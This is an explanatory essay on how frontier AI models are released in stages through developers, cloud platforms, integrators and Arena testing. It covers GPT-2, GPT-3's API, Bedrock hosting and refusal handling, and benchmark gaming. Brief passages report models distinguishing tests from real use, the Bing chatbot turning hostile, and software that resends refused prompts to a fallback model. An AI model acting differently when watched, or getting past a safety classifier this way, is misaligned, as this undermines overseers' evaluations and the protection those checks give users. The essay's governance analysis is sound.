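# How Frontier AI Models Are Released in Stages Through Cloud Platforms and Integrators

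## Suppliers, intermediaries and stages of release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It can write, translate, program and analyse documents, and other companies can build products on it. The company that trains such a model seldom releases it to everyone at once. Partners may test it first, selected organisations may use it before the public does, cloud services may start selling it later than the company's own website, and software firms may take months to add it to their products. This is called staged release, and researchers and companies have argued about it since 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four stages.

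### The parties

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the model. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), hosts models for business customers or sells them access. An integrator builds its own product on another company's model. The user at the end of this chain may be a private individual or an employee of a large customer. An intermediary is any company between the developer and the user, whether a cloud platform, an integrator or a reseller. Developers can also serve users directly through a first-party channel, meaning their own app or their own application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers.

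Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, use a more detailed scheme of six roles. They add data suppliers and firms that sell other firms services such as monitoring or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples), and they reserve the word "intermediary" for these service firms. They also note that one company can hold several roles at once. Microsoft, for example, rents out computing power through Azure and sells an AI assistant inside Office, while Google trains models, hosts them and builds products on them.

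Suppose a clerk at a bank asks the AI assistant in her word processor to summarize a customer's loan file. This is an ordinary way to reach an AI model. The bank has bought the assistant, and the bank's administrators decide which employees may use it and which folders it can read. The clerk controls little beyond the wording of her request.

The clerk's sentence goes first to the integrator, the software company that sells the assistant. The integrator's servers add standing instructions and passages from the loan file, choose a model if several are on offer, and perhaps screen the text for forbidden content. The clerk may see none of this. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, warn that an interface can hide the filters on top of a model, which gives users a skewed idea of how the model itself performs.

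The integrator then sends the assembled request to a cloud platform, which checks the integrator's account, charges for the use and passes the text to the model. The hosting arrangement determines which company operates the machines and which can read the logs. Under zero data retention, the company that serves the model promises not to store the request or the answer afterwards, usually with exceptions, such as when the law requires storage. This promise does not bind the integrator or the bank, which can keep their own copies.

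The developer has shaped the model's behaviour during training, decided which versions exist and written a policy on permitted uses. The route may also include a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer may run the classifier itself or leave it to the platform. A technique for getting a model past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. The summary then returns along the same route, and any company on the route can block or alter it.

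If the clerk used the assistant to prepare a fraud, each party would hold different evidence. The bank knows who she is, the integrator can see her whole request and its attachments, and the platform can see an account and its volume of traffic. The developer knows the model best but may never see what she wrote. Hopkins and colleagues list dispersed responsibility among the harms specific to AI supply chains. They also find that users can often see little of what happens upstream, although very large customers can put pressure on suppliers.

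### Release, deployment and availability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes model release from system deployment, although people use "release" and "deployment" interchangeably. Releasing a model means making it accessible to others, either by publishing its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) or by offering it through an API while the developer keeps the weights. Deploying a system means putting a model to real use together with tools and an interface. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The report's example of deployment by a second company is a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model.

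A developer can release a model once, and dozens of integrators can then deploy it, each on its own date and with its own instructions and filters. A developer can also deploy a model internally before any outsider knows it exists.

In commercial usage, a limited preview gives selected customers access to a model, often on condition that they do not use it in production, meaning in the live services their own customers depend on. General availability means that any eligible customer can get the model under standard terms, though eligibility rules can still exclude whole countries or lines of business.

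### Evaluate, then launch

The simplest picture of a model's path to the public is evaluate-then-launch. The developer tests the finished model once and, if the results are acceptable, releases it to everyone.

In Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, developers set out how they will manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Many of the commitments are conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer will add stronger security, restrictions and monitoring. According to their summary, Meta commits not to release a model that it rates "high" risk, and Amazon commits not to publicly deploy a model that passes a critical threshold without appropriate mitigations. Under both commitments, the company assesses the model itself and uses the result to decide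 whether to release it.

There are probably good reasons for writing the rules this way. A capability threshold describes a model, and the model's weights are the same for every user. A single launch decision also gives managers a deadline for the tests and outsiders a definite time to check whether the company kept its commitments.

Risk also depends on who has the model and what they can do with it. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that the frameworks of the time had no procedure for deciding either. OpenAI's framework mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for choosing them. They considered Anthropic a partial exception because it had begun to write about access controls and tiers of access. They proposed that companies evaluate each style of access, such as a chat window or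 fine-tuning, for each group of users, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking it. The criticism no longer applies to every framework. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, the South Korean company Naver provides for opening a risky system only to authorised users, and G42, of Abu Dhabi, lists phased rollouts among the safeguards for its third risk level.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be once deployed. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If some evidence emerges only after people start using a model, there is a case for releasing it to a small group first and monitoring the results. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, partly accommodates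 this approach in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It divides its advice into research, pre-deployment and post-deployment stages, but asks developers with a phased rollout to return to the guidance as their release plans progress.

The first customers in a preview are usually well known to the developer and well behaved, so seeing few problems is only weak evidence about what strangers will do with the model.

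### Four ways to stage a release

A developer can stage a release by user group, starting with testing partners, then vetted organisations in an approved-access programme, and finally the public. It can also stage a release by capability, publishing a smaller or weaker version first, or offering plain queries first and adding fine-tuning later.

Staging by safeguard means changing the protections around a model without changing the model itself. A developer might launch with strict classifiers and loosen them as it learns which blocks were unnecessary, or give some vetted users a version with fewer blocks. Staging by platform means opening one channel before another. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through its own hosted interface and added API access seven months later, as Solaiman (2023) records in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

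These methods can be combined freely. A model can be generally available on one platform and in preview on another, and on both it can refuse requests that it would answer for a vetted laboratory. Customers therefore don't learn much from news that a model has been released.

### From GPT-2 to the API

GPT-2 is a standard example of a release staged by capability, with model size used as a proxy. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model and published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters (weights). It released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on November 5, as The Next Web reported in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, cites concerns about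 fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as the reasons for holding back the larger versions.

OpenAI used the intervals between releases for research. According to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, four research institutions examined the 774-million version and the unreleased full model, and OpenAI planned to consider their findings in its next release decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts, and the scores out of ten were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI took the small last increase as an argument for publishing the full model, though other results were arguments against it. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's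 own detector caught the full model's output about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for use on its own. OpenAI released the full model anyway and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

That last finding deserves some caution. OpenAI had put the weights online at every stage, so it could not monitor how people used their copies or take the copies back. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Staging the release allowed time to study the model, but only because others who could have published an equivalent held back. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

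OpenAI also chose its own partners. Two years later, a Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), proposed audits during a staged release, with a neutral third party deciding who gets early access. An auditor who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and an independent "staged release board" could remove that worry. The board could also choose a wider range of first customers, which answers part of the objection about well-behaved ones.

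OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. It kept the weights private and in June 2020 began letting customers send text to the model through an API. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) called this a "private beta rather than general availability" and gave three reasons for not publishing the model. An API would bring in revenue, few outsiders could afford to run a model of that size, and the company could respond to misuse by restricting or ending access. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who its end users would be.

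OpenAI opened a second channel in September 2020 by licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, while the API continued as before (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI removed the API's waiting list in November 2021, citing progress with safeguards, but still limited access to developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

### Structured access, and access beyond release

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the new method and set out a theory of it. Under structured access, a developer arranges controlled, arm's-length interactions with an AI system instead of handing it out. The developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane concludes that cloud services suit this far better than software on the user's own hardware, where modification and reverse-engineering are hard to prevent.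 Much of the case for releasing models through the cloud rests on this argument. However, it assumes that the developer controls the service, which should be re-examined when a different company runs the servers.

Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arranged the release options on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (people use the model through a set interface), API or cloud access, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside research and audits easier but misuse harder to control, while more closed releases concentrate power in a few companies. Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly, because the other five levels describe what outsiders can do with a model, while staging describes movement between levels. That movement follows the developer's schedule only while the weights stay secure. In Solaiman's example,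 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage.

She also acknowledges that under gating, the practice of admitting only approved people, users can share passwords or screens, and a developer cannot fully monitor this. Gating still makes access harder to get, and the developer of a hosted model can revoke it.

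In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues ask whether people can use what a developer has released, which the gradient does not address. They divide access into resourcing (the hardware and money required), technical usability (whether people have the interfaces and skills to use the model) and utility (whether it meets their needs, such as working in their language). Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers, according to the paper. OpenAI does not release GPT-4's weights, but at the time of the paper a customer could send the model a million tokens (fragments of words) for $10, so by this measure the closed model was more accessible to most people.

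The distinction gives intermediaries a larger role than their name suggests. A cloud platform that hosts a model, or an integrator that builds it into a word processor, may have had no say in the release but still determine who uses the model and how many people do.

In the first months of GPT-3, one company chose the release date, wrote the rules, watched for abuse and could switch the service off. When a model reaches the bank clerk through a cloud platform and an integrator, at least three companies share those powers, and governments may claim some of them. This raises the questions of who decides when her bank gets a new model, and who sets the terms when the developer, the platform and the integrator each have their own contract. It also raises the questions of who detects misuse if the company that understands the model best cannot read the requests, and who can withdraw the model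 once thousands of offices depend on it.

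## How a model runs on someone else's cloud

Shevlane argued for releasing models through the cloud on the assumption that the developer controls the service. Many business customers now reach Claude or GPT through another company's platform, where the developer's role varies widely, depending mostly on who runs inference, the process of feeding a request through a trained model to get an answer. The company that runs inference needs a working copy of the weights, and the customer's text passes through its software.

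### Hosting arrangements

A customer who uses a developer's own API signs one contract with one company, which runs the whole service. Anthropic, for example, runs inference for the Claude API, sets the rate limits, filters requests, bills customers and can close their accounts.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs inference for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a documentation page comparing two ways to buy Claude through AWS, AWS also processes the data on Bedrock, sets the quotas and adds new features on its own schedule. Google runs a similar service within its Agent Platform, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. AWS can't run a model without the weights, so a copy of Claude must be stored on AWS's servers. A host can encrypt weights and restrict its own staff's access, so AWS's engineers may be unable to open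 the copy, but Anthropic still has to rely on AWS's security.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology that makes Claude available on Bedrock and Vertex AI (now Agent Platform) gives Anthropic no access to customers' instances or the content in them. The clause covers only what the technology allows, so it does not stop a platform from sharing content under another agreement. Anthropic's most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, have extra rules on retention and review.

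The same terms require customers to follow the cloud provider's policies and to pay the provider at Anthropic's current rates, unless they have agreed to other rates. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the platforms. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Vertex AI*, the platforms set their own retirement dates for each model, which can differ from those on the Claude API.

AWS sells a second service with a confusingly similar name, Claude Platform on AWS, in which Anthropic runs inference and AWS handles logins, access permissions and billing. When the service became generally available in May, AWS (2026) told customers that their data would leave the AWS security boundary for processing. The AWS region a customer picks during setup determines only which gateway receives the requests and where AWS keeps its logs and billing records. Anthropic may run the model in any of its data centres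 worldwide unless the customer restricts inference to the United States, which costs 10% more. In return for letting their data leave AWS, customers get new Claude models on the same day as Anthropic's direct customers.

Anthropic and AWS describe their legal roles differently. Anthropic calls itself the data processor (the company that handles data on a customer's behalf) for prompts and answers, and says AWS processes billing and identity metadata. AWS calls both companies "independent data processors". Both descriptions can be right if each company is the processor for its own share of the data, but a bank's lawyers would probably want that in writing. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock for companies that have strict regional requirements or need their data to stay within AWS's infrastructure.

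Anthropic also runs its own service on Google Cloud, which became generally available on October 22, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* explains that Anthropic processes the data, while Google provides the infrastructure and bills the customer. Claude is also available on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's service terms name only Bedrock and Vertex AI as environments that another company hosts and manages, which suggests that Anthropic runs the Foundry version itself.

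A customer can't tell from the invoice who runs a model. On October 21, Google put three OpenAI models into private preview for selected customers, who are billed through Google Cloud. Digital Matters noted that neither company had said who operates the service day to day.

Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models, hosts them on its cloud, Azure, and sells access to them. The licence covers the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and it has been non-exclusive since the companies revised their partnership in April 2026, according to Exame's *Microsoft negocia US$ 500 milhões em IA com dona do TikTok* (2026). A customer who buys GPT this way has a contract with Microsoft rather than with OpenAI.

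Outsiders know little about the limits of such licences. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents on relationships between AI companies and other organisations, but they acknowledge that these leave out private deals. Outsiders mostly have to infer from how OpenAI and Microsoft behave what OpenAI can still forbid Microsoft to do.

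Platforms also host open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which companies can, within some limits, download, adapt, host where they choose and use commercially without a fee. When a platform hosts such a model, it alone chooses the filters, keeps the logs, sets the price and decides whom to serve. As with GPT-2, the developer cannot monitor use or take copies back. It can still enforce its licence, but probably only through lawyers. A customer who dislikes one platform's filters can use the same model on another platform or run it on its own machines.

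The table below compares the arrangements. Some entries, especially those on weights and cutting off customers, are inferred from who operates the service rather than explicitly stated by the companies.

| Arrangement | Runs inference | Holds a working copy of the weights | Can read prompts | Sends the bill | Filters requests | Can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
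| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS; ordinarily not Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic's classifiers, plus AWS's optional filters | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, run by Google | Google | Google | Google; ordinarily not Anthropic | Google | Anthropic's filters, plus Google's | Google |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic, or AWS at the login |
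| Claude on Google Cloud, run by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Google's machines | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Google at the login |
| GPT on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Open-weight model on a platform | The platform | The platform and anyone who downloads them | The platform | The platform | The platform, if it chooses | The platform |

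### A request to Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock

Claude Fable 5 went on general sale through AWS on June 9, 2026, on Bedrock and on Claude Platform on AWS. In its announcement, AWS (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model without Fable's safety classifiers and said that only a small group of existing customers could use it.

Suppose the software company behind the bank clerk's assistant builds it on Fable 5 and buys the model through Bedrock. According to AWS's technical documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the company must change its account's data retention setting to opt in to review by AWS before it can use the model.

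The clerk's assembled prompt goes to a Bedrock address, and AWS decides where to run the model. Bedrock can keep a request in one region, keep it within a wider area such as the United States, or send it anywhere in the world. For Fable 5, AWS lists only worldwide routing for Frankfurt, London, Paris and its other European regions. Only Northern Virginia has the single-region option, and only through a separate address. A German bank's request would stay within AWS's infrastructure, as AWS promises, but AWS could process it on another continent. The general advice to choose Bedrock for regional reasons therefore needs checking for each model.

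Fable 5's classifiers then check for dual-use content in cybersecurity and biology, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a hospital laboratory and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions about a toxin. A classifier can block the prompt before inference begins or stop the model partway through an answer; otherwise, the clerk gets her summary.

Bedrock sends a classifier's refusal with HTTP 200, the status number web servers use when a request has succeeded. The body of the reply marks the refusal by setting the `stop_reason` field to `"refusal"`, and a second field, `stop_details`, gives the category of the restriction. If the assistant's software checked only the status number, it would treat the refusal as a finished answer and might show the clerk an empty box or half a paragraph.

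AWS warns that Fable 5 refuses considerably more often than earlier Claude models and advises customers to treat refusals as a main outcome their software must handle. A request to summarize a loan file should rarely trigger a cybersecurity or biology classifier, but a company that sells security software to hospitals would have to plan for refusals from the start.

The price of a refusal depends on when it happens. AWS charges nothing if a classifier blocks the prompt before inference begins. If a classifier stops an answer after 500 tokens, the customer pays for those 500 tokens even though the answer is useless. The charges appear on the AWS bill under the model provider's name, because AWS sells Fable 5 through its marketplace for other companies' products.

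When a model refuses a request, software can send the same request to a different model, which engineers call fallback. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offers alongside Fable 5 on Claude Platform on AWS, is an obvious candidate. Anthropic's developer documentation has pages on refusals and fallback and on a "fallback credit", so it evidently supports the practice on its own API. Most of that API's features also work on Claude Platform on AWS, though Anthropic lists exceptions.

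AWS's instructions for using Fable 5 on Bedrock explain how to recognise a refusal and what it costs, but don't describe an automatic switch to Opus 4.8. A Bedrock customer who wants a second model to answer should therefore expect to write code that reads the `stop_reason`, resends the prompt to the other model, and records which model replied. The customer pays only for the second attempt if the classifier blocked the prompt at the start, but also pays for the abandoned answer if the block came partway through. Fallback is safe only if the second model is less able to help with the dangerous version of the request or has adequate safeguards of its own.

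### Whose rules apply

Two companies set conditions on the clerk's request. AWS required the review setting, and Anthropic's model came with classifiers. Ansari (2026) claims more generally in *Beyond Training* that a request passing through a platform falls under the "intersection" of the developer's rules and the platform's, so customers cannot treat the developer's published rules as a full description of what applies to them.

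A customer may use the model only in ways that both the developer and the platform permit, which is often a narrower range than either permits alone. The customer must also meet the duties that each imposes. If the developer requires one kind of record-keeping and the platform requires another, the customer has to do both.

Ansari gives an example of each case, both from Google's Vertex AI. Google checks for suspected child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Claude, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. This screening narrows what a customer can do. Google also keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of the developer's retention practice. This retention rule adds a duty but doesn't forbid any particular request.

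Ansari, of the University of Chester, searched the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock for twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model after training. Commercial products already in production provided a technical basis for fifteen of them, but vendors often implement the same idea differently. AWS sells a filter called Guardrails, which customers configure themselves. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers have to call separately. Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm.

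Two companies can use the same model through different platforms and get different refusals, because the platforms run different checks. For a regulator, these checks are a useful second layer that the developer cannot turn off, but the customer may be unable to configure them or appeal against them.

The evidence for the intersection claim is thin. Both examples come from a single platform, and the survey covers the services' documented features, not their tested behavior. Ansari used keyword searches to confirm that each feature appeared in the vendor's documentation as of May 22, 2026, but did not read all of it line by line. The AWS evidence comes from one user guide of roughly 4,800 pages. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings of technical readiness and agreed exactly on five, but this check did not test whether developers' and platforms' rules intersect.

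The paper also bears on Shevlane's assumption of developer control, because Ansari considers cases where the company serving the model is the adversary, at three levels of capability. Of the 60 combinations of mechanism and capability level, he rates 11 as adequate protection, 20 as partial and 29 as inadequate. He rates none as adequate against a host with the resources of a state. A host that runs its own servers can disable the filters. Nobody else rated the combinations independently, but Ansari's reasoning is sound. When another company runs inference, structured access depends heavily on that company's cooperation and its contract with the developer.

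Ansari left Azure out of the survey because he regards it as OpenAI's service inside Microsoft's business controls. That is reasonable for a catalogue of technical mechanisms, since Azure would add few new ones. But Azure is an especially useful case for the intersection claim, because Microsoft has its own licence to sell the models.

### Chinese-owned customers on Azure

A cloud platform can sell a model to customers whom the developer excludes, so a customer doesn't always have to satisfy both companies' rules. According to *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells its models to companies in China. Microsoft does sell OpenAI's models there, and its partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on such sales.

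ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and mostly uses OpenAI's models. It was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant buyers of AI models through Azure. Bloomberg attributed much of this to unnamed people, and Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment. Bloomberg also reviewed a transcript of an internal meeting in July 2025, in which Microsoft's then chief commercial officer told staff that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory.

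Microsoft sells AI models in China only to established companies, not to individual developers, and it uses automated monitoring to help prevent customers from using the models to build competing products. Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft did not monitor customers in China more closely than others.

In November 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Microsoft was negotiating a further deal with ByteDance worth about $500 million. On November 18, a US House committee asked Microsoft for a briefing, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*. Microsoft replied that it enforces its terms of service, complies with the law and honours its agreements with partners. The companies had not announced a completed deal when Exame covered the talks the next day.

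The intersection claim fails on eligibility because Microsoft applies its own policy in place of OpenAI's and serves customers whom OpenAI would turn away. A Microsoft spokesperson defended this by citing the licence that lets Microsoft build OpenAI's technology into its own services, according to IT之家's *字节跳动被曝与微软洽谈 5 亿美元 Azure 合同，惹 OpenAI 强烈不满*.

OpenAI has kept some control. The Straits Times reported that, under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft does not host OpenAI's models in data centres in China, for fear that someone could steal them. Customers there use the models over the internet, hosted in places such as Singapore. Microsoft's Chinese business also does not offer Anthropic's models, as the intersection claim would predict, although the report does not give the reason. The platform's rules seem to apply in every case, while the developer's rules apply only to the extent that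 they are written into the contract or built into the model as safeguards.

OpenAI's own restrictions also don't ban all Chinese-owned customers. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies confirmed in July that they supply AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Much of the Chinese companies' spending on Azure supports their expansion abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources, so OpenAI might have accepted some of that business itself. The conflict is clearest for buyers inside China.

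OpenAI reportedly complained to Microsoft about distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. According to IT之家, Microsoft executives told OpenAI that they had found no evidence ByteDance was doing this, and that they believed it used the models mainly for tasks such as software development. OpenAI would find that hard to check because the requests run through Microsoft's servers.

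## Testing by partners before launch

Some intermediaries work with a model before its developer announces it. Suppose the software company behind the bank clerk's assistant gets an early version of a new model. Its engineers connect a test copy of the assistant to the model and run it on loan files for which they already have good summaries. A model that does better on public benchmarks can still break a product, for example by writing a full sentence where the software expects a bare number. The engineers report such failures to the developer, which may still have time to fix them. They also adjust their own instructions to the model so that the assistant is ready on launch day. If the trial goes well, the developer may ask for a performance figure or a sentence of praise to include in its announcement.

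A developer can therefore use one trial both to find faults and to sell the model. It needs its partners to report problems but has little reason to publish what they report.

### Early access for consultancies

In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that partners including Accenture, BCG, Deloitte and McKinsey would get early access to Gemini models and that their feedback would help refine the models. The press release didn't specify whether this access would come before launch, but Bloomberg's *Google Sets Up $750 Million Fund for Consultants to Adopt AI* (2026) cites an emailed statement that selected firms would use the models and give feedback ahead of launch. Deloitte's access covers Google DeepMind's "frontier models, including the Gemini family", according to Google Cloud's *Deloitte Accelerates AI Transformation on Gemini Enterprise* (2026), so it may extend to models outside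 that family.

Consultancies are useful testers because they work inside many kinds of company and see the badly scanned contracts and half-documented databases that a developer's own test sets probably lack. Deloitte had already given more than 25,000 staff access to Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for business users, and planned to expand to 100,000 licences.

The partners also sell Google's products. Google offered early access as part of a $750 million fund that pays partners for prototypes and staff training and gives them incentives to use its AI. The money can also pay for joint projects and "pre-sale activities", according to a longer version of the Bloomberg story in Consulting Magazine (2026). Google's head of partnerships called the partners "important channels for distributing AI technologies", and executives from Accenture and Deloitte praised the investment in the same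 press release.

A consultancy in this position has good reason to report faults to Google privately, since it will have to make the model work for its clients, but much less reason to tell those clients. In the announcement, Google did not explain how long before launch the firms would get a model, what they should test, or whether a serious fault would delay the release. It also gave no example of a change based on a partner's feedback, so outsiders cannot judge how much the testing matters.

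Finding dangerous capabilities takes specialists, some of whom work for governments. Consultants are unlikely to test whether Gemini will give instructions for making a nerve agent.

### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft let members of the public use GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat window, as a limited preview with a waiting list. Microsoft told users that the chat ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not name it. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been using it for five weeks.

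Within days of the launch, users found that the chatbot could become hostile or declare its love for them in long conversations. On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns each and fifty turns a day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. The company soon began to relax the limits.

The preview worked fairly well as a test. It exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed or failed to fix, and Microsoft could contain the fault by changing its product without waiting for a new model. But the people who found it were ordinary search engine users, who could not look up OpenAI's account of the model's risks because OpenAI had not yet acknowledged that the model existed.

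Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before deployment. Such a board suits a partnership in which either company can release the same model to the public. But it can only review what the companies bring to it, and a product team that tries a new model on a small share of live traffic may consider this an experiment rather than a deployment. A joint board therefore needs a rule on whether any tests are exempt from review and, if so, how small they must be.

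### Unreleased models on Arena

Developers can also test a model on the public without attaching any company's name to it. The best-known place to do this is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength, written β. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

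P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j)))

The site chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them into scores, most above 1,000. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead just under 52%.

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model earlier. It then gives the developer the results privately and removes the model. It also shares users' conversations with the developer, after using software to remove personal and sensitive data. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% must involve only public models, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80% of comparisons.

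*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers had used this arrangement. The researchers combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private entries, they collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

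They objected that a developer could test many variants and publish only the best score. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants. Each measured score contains some luck, because each variant meets a different sample of voters and opponents. If the developer keeps the highest score, it will on average keep a lucky one. For *N* variants with the same expected score,

E[max(β̂_1, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

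whenever *N* is at least two and the measured scores (β̂) vary. The inequality is correct, but it leaves open whether the advantage is large enough to matter.

Singh and colleagues tried to measure this by simulation and by experiment. The simulation is inconclusive, partly because they report two incompatible results, about 100 points for ten variants in their summary and about 50 points for twenty in the fuller description. In the experiment, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

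LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between variants, which they had not taken from Arena's data. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new users voted. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their difference was ordinary noise.

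LMArena is probably right about the size of the gain from luck. The margins overlap for the two 32B versions as well, and new votes should pull a lucky score back down. But private testing also lets a developer find out which of several different variants Arena's visitors like best, and new votes do not remove that advantage. According to The Decoder, LMArena called such testing "a positive thing" if it helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. It is positive to the extent that Arena's visitors want what other users need. The bank clerk needs a summary that gets the size of the loan right, but a visitor comparing two summaries may prefer the more fluent one.

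The two sides also disagreed about whether every developer had the same opportunity to test models privately. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said Cohere had entered private variants only for the study. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear and that some developers may not have known they could.

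Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and compared the results on ArenaHard, a benchmark designed to resemble the site. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the results are weak evidence of how people would vote. The objection to the numbers is fair, but it would be surprising if training on the site's own questions didn't help at all.

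Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private score and set a public limit on each developer's private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena's current rules include neither measure and openly allow several variants. If Arena tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

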